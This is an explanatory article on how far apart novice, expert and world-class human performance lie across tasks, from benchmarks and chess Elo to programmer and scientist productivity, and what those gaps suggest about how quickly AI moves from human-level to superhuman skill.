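# Gaps between novice, expert and world-class human skill, and how quickly AI passes from human-level to superhuman performance

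## What do base, expert and world-class skill mean, and how is the distance between them measured?

People's skill varies far more at some tasks than at others. Nearly every adult can tell a cat from a dog, for example, but very few can play chess well enough to challenge a professional. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these differences because an improving AI system has to pass through the levels of human skill. A chess program that improves every year beats beginners first, then club players, then perhaps everyone.

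Forecasters want to know how long an AI system that does a job about as well as an ordinary person will take to surpass the best person alive. Some people think it could happen within a month, and others think it could take twenty years. Some argue that human brains are so alike that a machine must be able to go from ordinary to brilliant quickly. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases that suggest otherwise, mostly board games in which programs took decades to go from weak play to the top level.

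The answer matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it across most cognitive work. Governments and companies would have almost no time to react to a takeoff that lasted weeks, while one that lasted decades would include a long period when machines and people of mixed ability work side by side.

### The rungs of skill

Base skill is the performance of an ordinary adult who knows a task's rules or instructions but has no other training in it, such as someone who learned this morning how the chess pieces move. The median practitioner is the middle-ranked person among those who regularly do the task or work in the field. An expert has years of training and performs at a recognised professional standard. World-class performers are the best few alive in a field. The human range is the span from base skill to the best human performance. The crossing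 time is how long AI takes to go from one stated skill level to another, usually from base skill to above the best human.

The distance between these levels varies widely across activities. An ordinary adult without surgical training can do essentially no surgery, while the median surgeon is already an expert. In a hobby such as crosswords, the median practitioner may be only modestly better than a newcomer.

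"Human-level" can refer to any of these skill levels. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam for language models with four options per question and subjects from chemistry to law. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on such tests, lists 34.5% for paid online workers and 89.8% for experts. Random guessing would score 25%, and MMLU's creators estimated the expert figure rather than measuring it. A model that scores 60% is well above human level if that means paid online workers, but well below it if that means experts.

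Even for a given skill level, the score depends on which experts took the test. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that its creators selected partly because experts tended to get them right and non-experts tended to get them wrong. The Policy Lab's list has two expert scores for it, 81.2% for the specialists in the original study and 69.7% for a group with PhD-level training whom OpenAI recruited later. A model scoring 75% would have beaten the second group but not the first. Leading models now score above both groups. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 85–88%, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also places them above PhD-level experts on this test.

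Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full breadth of human ability, have the same problem. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected that an older definition, based on what people can typically do, left open "which people?" They instead rank systems by percentile among adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of such adults and an "Expert" system the 90th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the scale gives the two highest levels as the 99th percentile and "outperforms 100% of humans".

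Other papers use a different reference group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult", and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of group matters for a skill like programming. The median adult with a secondary education cannot program, so a system at that person's level has base skill, while a system that matches the median adult who can program is at the level of a median practitioner. Burnell and colleagues designed their sample for broad faculties such as memory and reasoning, where the choice makes less difference, but a reader who sees only the phrase "matches the median human" cannot tell which group the median comes from.

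Strictly, a "superhuman" system is better than every human at a stated task under stated conditions, but researchers have often used the word more loosely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of language understanding on which AI systems had supposedly overtaken people. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten such tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the humans were mostly crowd workers, whereas IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. On one task the workers earned about $3.60 an hour. On most of the tasks, the humans answered a sample of 100 questions while the machines answered the full test. Some human scores were averages across individuals and others were majority votes.

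Of these flaws, low pay probably lowered the human scores, while voting raised them, sometimes by a lot. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the Policy Lab lists 77% for the average online worker and 98% for a panel, which got credit for a puzzle if at least two of its members solved it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) reviews 115 human baselines in AI testing and identifies shortcomings in how researchers produced them, so the problem is not limited to SuperGLUE.

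Even a careful study can easily miss the most skilled people. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about one chance in a thousand of including anybody from the top one in a million. Burnell and colleagues set their most demanding profile at the 99th percentile, and explain in a note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. They also ask that people and machines work under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools, since a calculator changes a person's level of arithmetic. Games largely avoid the sampling problem because their champions are publicly known and can be invited to take part.

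### Three distances that people call "the gap"

The distance between someone who does a task badly and someone who does it superbly can mean three things. The first is the difference in their results. The second is the training the weaker performer would need to catch up, which is naturally measured in hours or years of practice, though some people would never get there. The third is the research and computation needed to move a machine from the weaker performance to the stronger. AI Impacts calls this third distance development effort and distinguishes it from performance, but offers no formal unit for it.

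The gap between people's results, the practice a person needs to close it, and the time AI takes to cross it need not all be large or all be small. People vary widely in how well they can multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, and someone who is bad at it would need long practice to become good. For a machine the distance is almost nothing, because a circuit that can multiply such numbers at all already does it better than anyone. Adults recognise cats about equally well without taking lessons, yet engineers worked for decades before computers could do it reliably. A forecaster who has only measured the gap between two people's results therefore knows little about how long AI will take to cross it.

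Many forecasters measure the distance an AI must cover between skill levels in effective compute, the amount of training computation that older algorithms would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and a new algorithm needs only a tenth as much for a given result, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). In a hypothetical case where base skill and the best human skill are two OOMs apart and effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the crossing time is two years.

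The two inputs to that division are hard to find, and the first depends on how the forecaster scored the people at either end.

### Ratios and error rates

The simplest measure is a performance ratio, one performer's result divided by another's. It needs a scale with a true zero, such as money earned or metres run. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The gap therefore changes with the length of the race, even though everyone agrees on how to measure running speed.

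Ratios also fail when the weaker performer scores zero. AI Impacts cites a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The ratio between these scores is infinite, but it might have been two or three if the same students, with the same ability, had taken an easier test.

Where a task consists of many questions, testers usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy has an awkward property near the top of its range. A performer who improves from 95% to 99% gives about 4% more correct answers, which sounds like a minor gain. The same performer's errors fall from five in a hundred to one in a hundred, a fivefold cut. Compare a performer who goes from 50% to 54%:

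| Improvement | Rise in correct answers | Errors divided by | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 54% | 8% | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| 95% to 99% | 4% | 5 | 5.2 |

Both performers gained four percentage points. The first had the larger proportional increase in correct answers, but the second had by far the larger proportional reduction in errors. The more useful column depends on what the answers are for. A student collecting marks cares about correct answers, while a bank that automates a million payments cares whether 50,000 or 10,000 of them go wrong.

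Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, which can conceal headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best performance the task allows. If experts already score 99% on a test, a machine that understands the subject far better can beat them by only one percentage point. Some of that gain may not reflect skill. Declerck and colleagues found errors and ambiguous items in the official answers to the language tests they studied, and a machine can gain marks on such items by learning the quirks of the answer key.

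### Elo ratings and the chess example

Competitive games have no marks to count, only wins, draws and losses. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns these into a number for each player such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. A standard form of the rule, which the Irish Chess Union publishes in its *Basic Rating Formulae*, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

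Here d is the opponent's rating minus one's own. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. A player who is 200 points stronger has d = −200 and an expected score of 0.76. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses or 52 wins and 48 draws, because the formula gives only the average score.

After an event, the organisers subtract each player's expected score from their actual score, multiply the difference by a constant, K, and add the result to the player's rating. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets K at 20 for most adult players below 2400, so such a player gains ten points for beating an equally rated opponent. The calculation uses only results against other rated players.

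AI Impacts puts the human range of chess ratings at roughly 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. The top rating is still about 2800, though the player who holds it is now a former champion. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804. The range from 800 to 2800 spans 2,000 points, or ten steps of 200. At each step, the stronger player is expected to score 76% against the weaker one, which is a clear but not crushing advantage.

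An expected score of 0.76 at each step corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1, and over ten steps these odds multiply to 100,000 to 1. By the formula, the beginner at the end of the row would score about one point against the champion in 100,000 games.

The figure is best read as a calculation from the rating scale, since nobody has played that match. Statistical tests of real games suggest that weaker players do somewhat better against stronger ones than Elo's model predicts. FIDE's conversion table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.00 once the difference exceeds 735 points. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so the beginner's 800 must come from another federation or website, and ratings from separate pools of players do not match exactly. In April 2018, for example, Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from FIDE and 2473 from the United States federation.

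FIDE's regulations call the rating scale "an arbitrary one", and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A champion at 2800 is not three and a half times as good as a beginner at 800. If FIDE added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted results would stay the same, but the ratio between these two ratings would drop to about two.

The size of rating differences depends on how much luck affects the result. In a game of pure luck, everyone would have the same rating. If chess ratings had always been based on who won ten-game matches rather than single games, the better player would win more reliably, and the same people's ratings would spread over many more points. An Elo gap in chess is therefore not comparable to a gap of the same size in poker.

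Elo is especially useful for studying AI because it has no ceiling. A program that beats the champion 76% of the time is rated 200 points above the champion, a program that beats that one equally often is rated 400 above, and so on for as long as the game allows better play. Testers can apply the same method to exams by treating the questions as opponents. Improving from 50% to 54% correct then adds 28 points, while improving from 95% to 99% adds 287.

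### Ranks, percentiles and standard deviations

Other scales compare a performer with other people. The crudest is rank order, which shows who is ahead but not by how much. ChessBase reports that Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 rating points behind Carlsen, which gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.52 against either. His rank would be the same if he led by 100 points.

A performer's percentile is the percentage of a group that they outperform. Percentiles compress the top of the range. If the group is all of humanity, some 80 million people are above the 99th percentile. Chess shows how much percentiles and Elo can differ as measures of the distance between players. In July 2015, FIDE listed 10,385 active players rated 2200 or higher. A player who climbed from 2200 to 2400 overtook 79% of them. Climbing from 2400 to 2800 took twice as many Elo points but meant overtaking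 almost all of the remaining 21%, since only four players were above 2800.

The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a group spreads around its average, preserves more information about differences among top performers. If skill follows the bell-shaped normal curve, a performer two SDs above the average is ahead of about 97.7% of the group, and one three SDs above is ahead of about 99.9%. These percentages do not apply to the Putnam scores, which do not follow that curve, as a third of entrants scored zero. The comparison group must also be specified, because a competent accountant may be several SDs above the general public at reading a balance sheet but average among accountants.

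Romero and colleagues propose a scale that deliberately spreads out the highest levels of skill. They define a task's level as −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could do it, and they estimate the logarithm's base separately for each ability. With base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Their data come from school pupils and test volunteers, so they ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, and the levels therefore depend partly on the model's guesses.

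Ranks, percentiles and scales based on shares of the population have an upper limit because the population is finite. The best of about eight billion people is just under level 10 on the scale of Romero and colleagues (again with base 10), and a machine slightly better than that person gets the same mark as one that is vastly better. Percentiles can therefore show that an AI system has passed the human range, but not by how much. A distance in SDs can show how far, if the task has a measurable score with room above the best human scores, because a machine can score any number of SDs above the human average.

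The size of the gap between an ordinary person and an expert, and even which of them ranks higher, depends on the scale used. The Policy Lab placed groups of people on a common scale with AI models, building on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that treats a test as difficult if AI models do badly on it. When the analysts used only technical and scientific tests, the groups ranked in the expected order, with the average human at 0.55, experts in a field at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. When they included every test they had, the average human ranked above the experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were long hard for machines, so the method gave them a lot of credit for doing well.

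## How large are the gaps in different kinds of work?

Physical measurements such as height and weight avoid many of these problems. The American psychologist David Wechsler used many of them to study how much people differ. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he gathered about ninety sets of data on traits and abilities, from body temperature to card sorting, in groups of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each group, he took the people who would rank 2nd and 999th out of a thousand and divided the higher measurement by the lower. He skipped the 1st and 1,000th because errors and freak cases tend to fall at the extremes.

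The ratios were small. At most tasks that took some skill, the best person in a thousand was about two or three times as good as the worst. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 1.28 for the height of American soldiers, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight and 2.50 for card sorting. One of the largest was 3.81, for a difficult learning test. Wechsler also reported 2.30 for IQ, but that figure deserves less weight because an IQ of zero would not mean a complete lack of intelligence.

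The running speeds from AI Impacts roughly agree with Wechsler's ratios for skilled tasks. The twofold gap over 100 metres is typical of those ratios, but the fourfold gap over a mile is outside his usual range. His method was bound to leave out world-class runners and could also leave out people at the bottom of the human range. AI Impacts estimates that people commonly differ in height by a factor of 1.5 and in extreme cases by a factor of four. Wechsler's soldiers differed less, presumably in part because armies turn away very short recruits.

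The psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed *The Range of Human Capacities*, accepted its ratios for physical traits but doubted that mental abilities varied so little. He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year. It had hundreds of questions and a two-hour limit, and scores ran from about 50 near the bottom to 400 near the top, a ratio of eight. Stephenson thought that a longer test with more questions would widen the gap, and that a more varied group could push the ratio into the hundreds. As with the Putnam competition, the ratio depends partly on how the examiners set the questions.

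According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this advantage leads to vast differences in output.

### Ordinary jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that workers' output varies more in jobs that require them to process more information. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 research review by Daniel and Todd, gives mail carriers, cooks and physicians as examples of the three levels.

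These percentages translate into fairly modest ratios. A mail carrier one SD above the average delivers about 1.5 times as much as one who is one SD below it. The ratio is 1.9 for cooks and 2.8 for physicians. Output varies considerably more in sales jobs, which Hunter and colleagues treated separately.

Hunter and colleagues adjusted the raw data for two opposing biases. Measurement error exaggerates the differences between workers, because output counted over a short period may reflect a good week for some people and a bad one for others. Hiring narrows the range, because employers have already rejected many of the weaker applicants. The adjusted figures describe everyone who applies for such jobs, including people who would not be hired.

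Daniel and Todd used the same data to estimate how much the best applicants outperform the median applicant. At the 99th percentile, a mail carrier produces 1.4 times as much as the median and a cook 1.7 times as much. For the best in ten thousand, the figures are 1.7 and 2.2 respectively. The review gives no such figure for physicians, because Hunter and colleagues found that output in high-complexity jobs does not follow a normal curve. If it did, a standard deviation of 48% would put the 99th percentile at 2.1 times the median. On a log-normal curve, which has a longer upper tail, the figure would be 2.9.

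### The dispute over programmers

The claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others grew out of an experiment comparing two ways of debugging. In 1966, researchers at the System Development Corporation in California wanted to know whether programmers debug faster at a terminal connected to the computer or by handing in their program and waiting two hours for the output. Twelve experienced professionals each wrote and debugged two programs, one that found the way through a maze and one that evaluated algebraic expressions. Each programmer debugged one program at the terminal and the other with the two-hour wait.

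In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant found that working at a terminal was faster than working offline, but they thought the "striking individual differences" between programmers might matter more. On one task the slowest person needed 170 hours and the fastest 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. People in the software industry have quoted such numbers ever since. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, for example, cites the study's ratios of about 20 to 1 for coding and over 25 to 1 for debugging as background to the phrase "10x".

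Prechelt (1999) went back to the raw data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The 28:1 ratio compared people at terminals with people who had to wait for their output, and the largest gap within either group was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers, including the two slowest, had ignored the recommended programming language and worked in assembly language, where the programmer writes out the machine's individual instructions. Without those three, the ratio fell to 9.5 to 1.

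Prechelt acknowledged that that is still close to ten. His more basic objection was that the ratio between the slowest and fastest person grows as researchers add people, because sooner or later somebody will take even longer. He preferred to split each group into a faster and a slower half and compare the median person in each. Across 61 experiments or parts of experiments, with 614 participants, the median person in the slower half usually took about twice as long as the one in the faster half. Between the slowest and fastest quarters, the ratio was usually only two or three.

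Many of Prechelt's participants were computer science students, whose similar training may have narrowed the gap. Some also saved time by handing in worse work, and hours alone don't measure that difference in quality. But he cites a field study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

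None of this shows whether the same people are fast every time. Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had better data on that question. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he examined 494 people, mostly professionals, who had each written the same ten programs in C during a course. Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*, an interview with him, describes the exercises as an afternoon's work for a reasonably experienced programmer, with any difficult algorithm supplied.

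On a single exercise, the slowest programmer took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the middle half of the group took between about 0.6 and 1.25 times the average, a spread of roughly two to one. When Nichols ranked all 494 programmers on each exercise, a typical programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart. Of the 494, 482 beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. About half of the variation in performance was within individual programmers rather than between them.

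Nichols describes the variation within a person as day-to-day variation, but some of it may have come from differences between the exercises, since a programmer who is quick with statistics may be slow with linked lists. If half the variance is within-person, removing it lowers the SD by only about 30%, because the variance is the square of the SD. The lasting gap between programmers would then be about 70% as wide as it looks.

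The share within each person also depends on the scale used to measure productivity. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen reanalysed the same 494 people using the logarithm of their productivity and put that share at 37%. He found 36% in a separate group of 20 Norwegian professionals. Nichols found that a few very slow people produced most of the range, whereas Jørgensen found a long tail of very productive ones. Both descriptions can fit the same people. Suppose three programmers finish a task in one, two and four hours. The slowest stands out when we measure hours, finishing two hours after the middle one, but the fastest stands out when we measure tasks per hour, because the scores are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

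Across 21 tasks in four data sets, Jørgensen found that a programmer at the 90th percentile was on average about four times as productive as one at the 10th. The smallest gap, only 1.26 to 1, was on a task that 85 of 100 professionals failed to complete acceptably. That ratio compares only the speeds of the 15 who succeeded, so it leaves out the most important difference on that task, which is between those who could do it and those who could not. Most experiments on programmers have the same weakness, because they use exercises that nearly any professional can finish and so cannot show how far ahead the best are on problems that no one else can solve.

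Records from real workplaces include harder problems, but they also reflect things other than skill. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the top person alone completed 8.3%, but some of the others worked on that software only part-time. Overall, the evidence supports a ratio of about ten between the best and worst of a small group, but a much smaller one between good and ordinary programmers on routine work.

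### Science, bestsellers and start-ups

In science, researchers can at least count publications. The physicist William Shockley counted them at several research laboratories in 1957, and explained the differences between researchers by several abilities multiplying together. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Like the 28 to 1 ratio for programmers, this figure compares extremes and has the same drawback.

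In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues released a larger dataset covering 2,887 physicists who had published at least ten papers and stayed active for twenty years. It therefore leaves out everyone with only base skill in physics. Daniel and Todd calculate from it that a physicist at the 99th percentile writes 3.8 times as many papers as the group's median physicist and receives 7.5 times as many citations. The top 1% write 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations.

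Publication counts in physics are about twice as concentrated at the top as cooks' output. Daniel and Todd say that the top 1% of cooks account for 3.7% of output, which would make physicists' papers hardly more concentrated than cooks' output. Todd's shorter summary, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, repeats a range of 3–4% for ordinary jobs. Those shares are about twice what the review's own SDs imply. On a normal curve with an SD of 32% of the mean, the top 1% average about 1.85 times the mean and so produce about 1.85% of the total.

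Commercial success is far more lopsided. Among novelists who have spent at least six weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, an author at the 99th percentile stays there 26 times as long as the median author, according to a curve fitted to the data. The top 1% account for 46% of these authors' weeks on the list. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology firms, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. A ratio to the median founder often can't be computed because the median is zero. In another set of figures in the review, about 75% of founders ended up with nothing.

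Researchers call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme results are much more common than on a normal curve, so that a few people can account for a large part of the total. The term is used for outcomes as different as physicists' papers and start-up fortunes. Daniel and Todd find that the top 1% account for between 4% and over 80% of the total in heavy-tailed fields, and they advise readers to ask how heavy the tail is instead of whether there is one.

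### Do most people perform close to the average?

Psychologists who study work have argued over how often a few people far outperform the rest. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a small number of stars produced far more than they would under a normal distribution. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) concluded that job performance is normally distributed, with most people near the average.

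The disagreement comes largely from what each side measured. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cumulative Advantage* that O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted the results of people's work, while Beck and colleagues defined performance as behaviour, meaning what employees do on the job. Beck and colleagues accepted that the variables in the earlier data showed "vast departures from normality", but thought that most psychologists would not call those variables job performance.

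Basketball shows how both can be right. Beck and colleagues found no heavy tail in the points professional players score per minute played. Career totals also depend on playing time, and coaches give better scorers more minutes and keep them for more seasons. A modest difference in scoring rate can therefore become a large difference in totals. In call centres, the average time an employee spends on a call also has a thin tail.

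The choice of scale can also limit how large a measured gap can be. Daniel and Todd give the example of IMDb film ratings, which run from 1 to 10, so no film can score more than ten times as high as another, however much better it is. Yet one film can easily earn a thousand times as much as another at the box office. A manager's rating of staff from one to five would hide large differences in the same way.

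Which side's measure is right depends on the question. Scoring rates show how differently two people play basketball, while totals show who produced a club's points. Aguinis and colleagues have since used "productivity" for countable results, to distinguish them from behaviour.

*On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, by Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, examines research grants, Olympic medals and the victories of German fighter aces in the Second World War. The researchers note that heavy-tailed success is common in competition but could reflect either runaway dominance or a fair chance for skill to accumulate.

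### Achievements and predictions

Most of the large ratios above compare what people had already achieved. A publisher signing a new author, or an employer hiring a programmer, has to predict how well each person will do. Daniel and Todd call actual results ex-post performance and expected results ex-ante performance, and the gap between people is smaller in expected results.

80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery, in which one player wins a fortune and the rest win nothing. The outcomes are extremely unequal, but the best possible prediction before the draw would have been the same for every player, because every ticket was worth the same.

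Real work falls somewhere between a lottery and a perfectly predictable contest. The best prediction for a person is the average of all the results that person might get, with good luck and with bad. Averaging removes the extremes. If the predictions use the available information as well as possible, then:

variance of results = variance of predictions + variance of prediction errors

The last term is above zero whenever luck or unknown circumstances play a part, so predictions must vary less than results do.

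On the scale Jørgensen used for Nichols's 494 programmers, lasting differences between people had a variance of 0.22, and differences within the same person had a variance of 0.13. If both follow a normal curve on that scale, a programmer at the 90th percentile on one exercise is about 4.6 times as productive as one at the 10th. Between people at the same percentiles of lasting speed, the gap is a factor of 3.3. If an employer has seen each person do only one exercise, the gap between the employer's predictions at the two percentiles is smaller still, a factor of 2.6, because each person may have been having a good or bad day.

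Luck matters even more for a single scientific paper. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as a factor for the scientist multiplied by a factor for luck. Daniel and Todd calculate that, at the 99th percentile, the scientist's factor is 2.9 times the median and the luck factor is 9.4 times the median. Over a long career, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and differences between scientists account for most of the remaining gap in total citations. A scientist's first 20 or 50 papers therefore give a reasonable forecast of later standing.

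Some of the difference between mathematicians shows up before their careers begin. Among competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, each additional point is associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, scoring ten more points out of 42 is associated with about 55% more citations. That is a substantial gap for a test taken in one's teens, but it is far smaller than the gap between the most and least cited mathematicians.

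Daniel and Todd guess that predictable performance is also heavy-tailed in many complex fields, though they call this debatable and became slightly less confident of it while writing the review. They found direct evidence only in science. For bestsellers and start-ups, much less of the measured gap may have been predictable.

Even a predictable gap in results may not be a gap in skill. A famous novelist's next book will predictably outsell a newcomer's even if the two are equally good, because readers know the name and the publisher spends more on advertising. An AI system that wrote as well as the famous novelist would not automatically get those readers. Estimates of how much a machine must improve should therefore give less weight to the largest ratios between human achievements, particularly those for sales and company values.

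The studies compare different groups, so equal ratios in the table below do not mean equally large differences in skill.

| Domain | Groups compared | Scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and simple abilities | 999th and 2nd in a line of 1,000 | Physical measurement or test score | 1.04 to 3.81 times |
| Running | Fastest and mediocre runners | Speed over 100 metres; over a mile | 2 times; 4 times |
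| Mail carriers | 99th percentile and median applicant | Output | 1.4 times |
| Cooks | 99th percentile and median applicant | Output | 1.7 times |
| Programming, one task | 90th and 10th percentiles of those who finished | Tasks per hour | About 4 times |
| Programming, lasting speed | 90th and 10th percentiles of 494 course members | Tasks per hour, calculated | About 3.3 times |
| Research laboratories | Top and least productive researchers | Publications | Often 10 times or more |
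| Physics | 99th percentile and median, long careers only | Papers; citations | 3.8 times; 7.5 times |
| Bestselling fiction | 99th percentile and median, authors with six or more weeks on the list | Weeks on the list | 26 times |
| Start-ups | Top 0.5% and all Y Combinator companies | Share of market value | More than two-thirds of the total |

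## Why are the gaps wider in some kinds of work than in others?

A mail carrier at the 99th percentile delivers 1.4 times as much as the median carrier, while a novelist at the 99th percentile of bestselling authors stays on the list 26 times as long as the median author in that group. Part of the difference comes from the work itself and would also affect a machine doing it. The rest comes from human biology, how markets reward people, or whom researchers choose to measure.

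### Levels, ceilings and headroom

Noughts and crosses leaves little room for skill. A child can learn in an afternoon how never to lose, and two players who know how will draw every game. They play at the game's ceiling, the best performance it allows, so nothing can play better than the best humans. Chess also has a ceiling, but it is far above a beginner's play, with many distinguishable levels of skill in between.

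Several people have tried to count such levels. The backgammon champion Bill Robertie, in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), builds a chain from the world's best player down to a complete beginner, in which each player beats the next 75% of the time. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's depth as the length of a similar chain with a win rate of at least 60%. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) instead measures how widely the Elo ratings of regular players spread.

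| Game | Levels with 75% steps | Levels with 60% steps (lower bounds) | SD of Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | 40 | 279 |
| Chess | 14 | 16 | 172 |
| Draughts | 8 | 8 | – |
| Backgammon | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| Poker | 8 | 1 | 18–23 |

The counts are rough. The Gammon Press admits to guessing some of them, and another version of its chart, in The Independent, gives poker 10 instead of 8. The two columns of levels are also inconsistent. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points and a 75% win rate to 191, so 60% steps should produce about 2.7 times as many levels as 75% steps. For Go, Cauwet and colleagues cite a count of 13 levels with 75% steps, based on European ratings, which they convert to about 35 with 60% steps. The 2,000 points between a chess beginner and a champion make about 29 levels with 60% steps. Go may well be deeper than chess, but probably not two or three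 times as deep.

Backgammon and poker score higher in the first column largely because The Gammon Press compares contests of four or five hours, such as a 25-point backgammon match, and luck evens out over that time. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* gives the example of "coin-chess", in which players toss a three-sided coin and play chess only if it lands on the third side. Otherwise, the coin decides the winner. Coin-chess has fewer levels than chess, but playing it well takes the same knowledge. The essay suggests measuring depth by how much a player gains from extra effort, or a program from extra computation.

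The count also depends on which players are eligible. Cauwet and colleagues imagine Go players who use their first stones to write a number on the board, and then the player with the higher number resigns. These players form an enormously long chain in which each beats the next, though none knows anything about Go. The same definition also makes "Who was born first?" a very deep game.

Even sensible players cannot be ranked perfectly by skill, because one opening may do well against a second and badly against a third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games and found that such cycles are common at middling levels and become rarer towards the top, where the stronger player wins more or less regardless of style. A rating therefore summarises the difference between two champions better than the difference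 between two club players.

The range of skill in a game depends partly on the game itself, not only on its players. Cauwet and colleagues had the same set of programs play Chinese dark chess, a variant with hidden pieces, on a normal board and on one twice the size. The gap between the weakest and strongest programs was 271 Elo points on the normal board and 324 on the larger one.

*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo seminar notes, estimates that perfect chess play would rate between 3500 and 4000 Elo. Its argument is that if Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, could score at least 25% against every possible opponent, the Elo formula would not allow any player a rating more than about 200 points higher, which would be in the 3800s at most. According to the notes, Stockfish plausibly could, but nobody has proved it. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000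 ever be exceeded?*, guesses that the limit is about 4000, reasoning that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing.

These estimates put perfect play 700 to 1,200 points above the best human, who is rated about 2800. The range from beginner to best human is 2,000 points, so by this measure people have covered well over half the distance from a beginner's play to perfection. But draws compress the top of the scale, and a player who understands chess far better than a near-perfect opponent may gain very few points from it.

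A deep task leaves room for wide gaps between people but doesn't always produce them, as the example of recognising cats showed. Something else has to make their skill differ.

### When abilities multiply

Shockley's explanation of the differences between researchers is one way this could happen. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. Shockley treated output as the product of these eight abilities:

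output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

If a task has eight steps and their contributions multiply, someone who is 50% better at every step produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much. If the contributions added up instead, the same person would produce only 50% more.

The formula also predicts how output will vary across a laboratory. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(output) = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log F₈

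The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal curve, as long as no single one dominates. If the logarithm of output follows a normal curve, output is log-normal, which means that most people produce modest amounts and a few produce far more.

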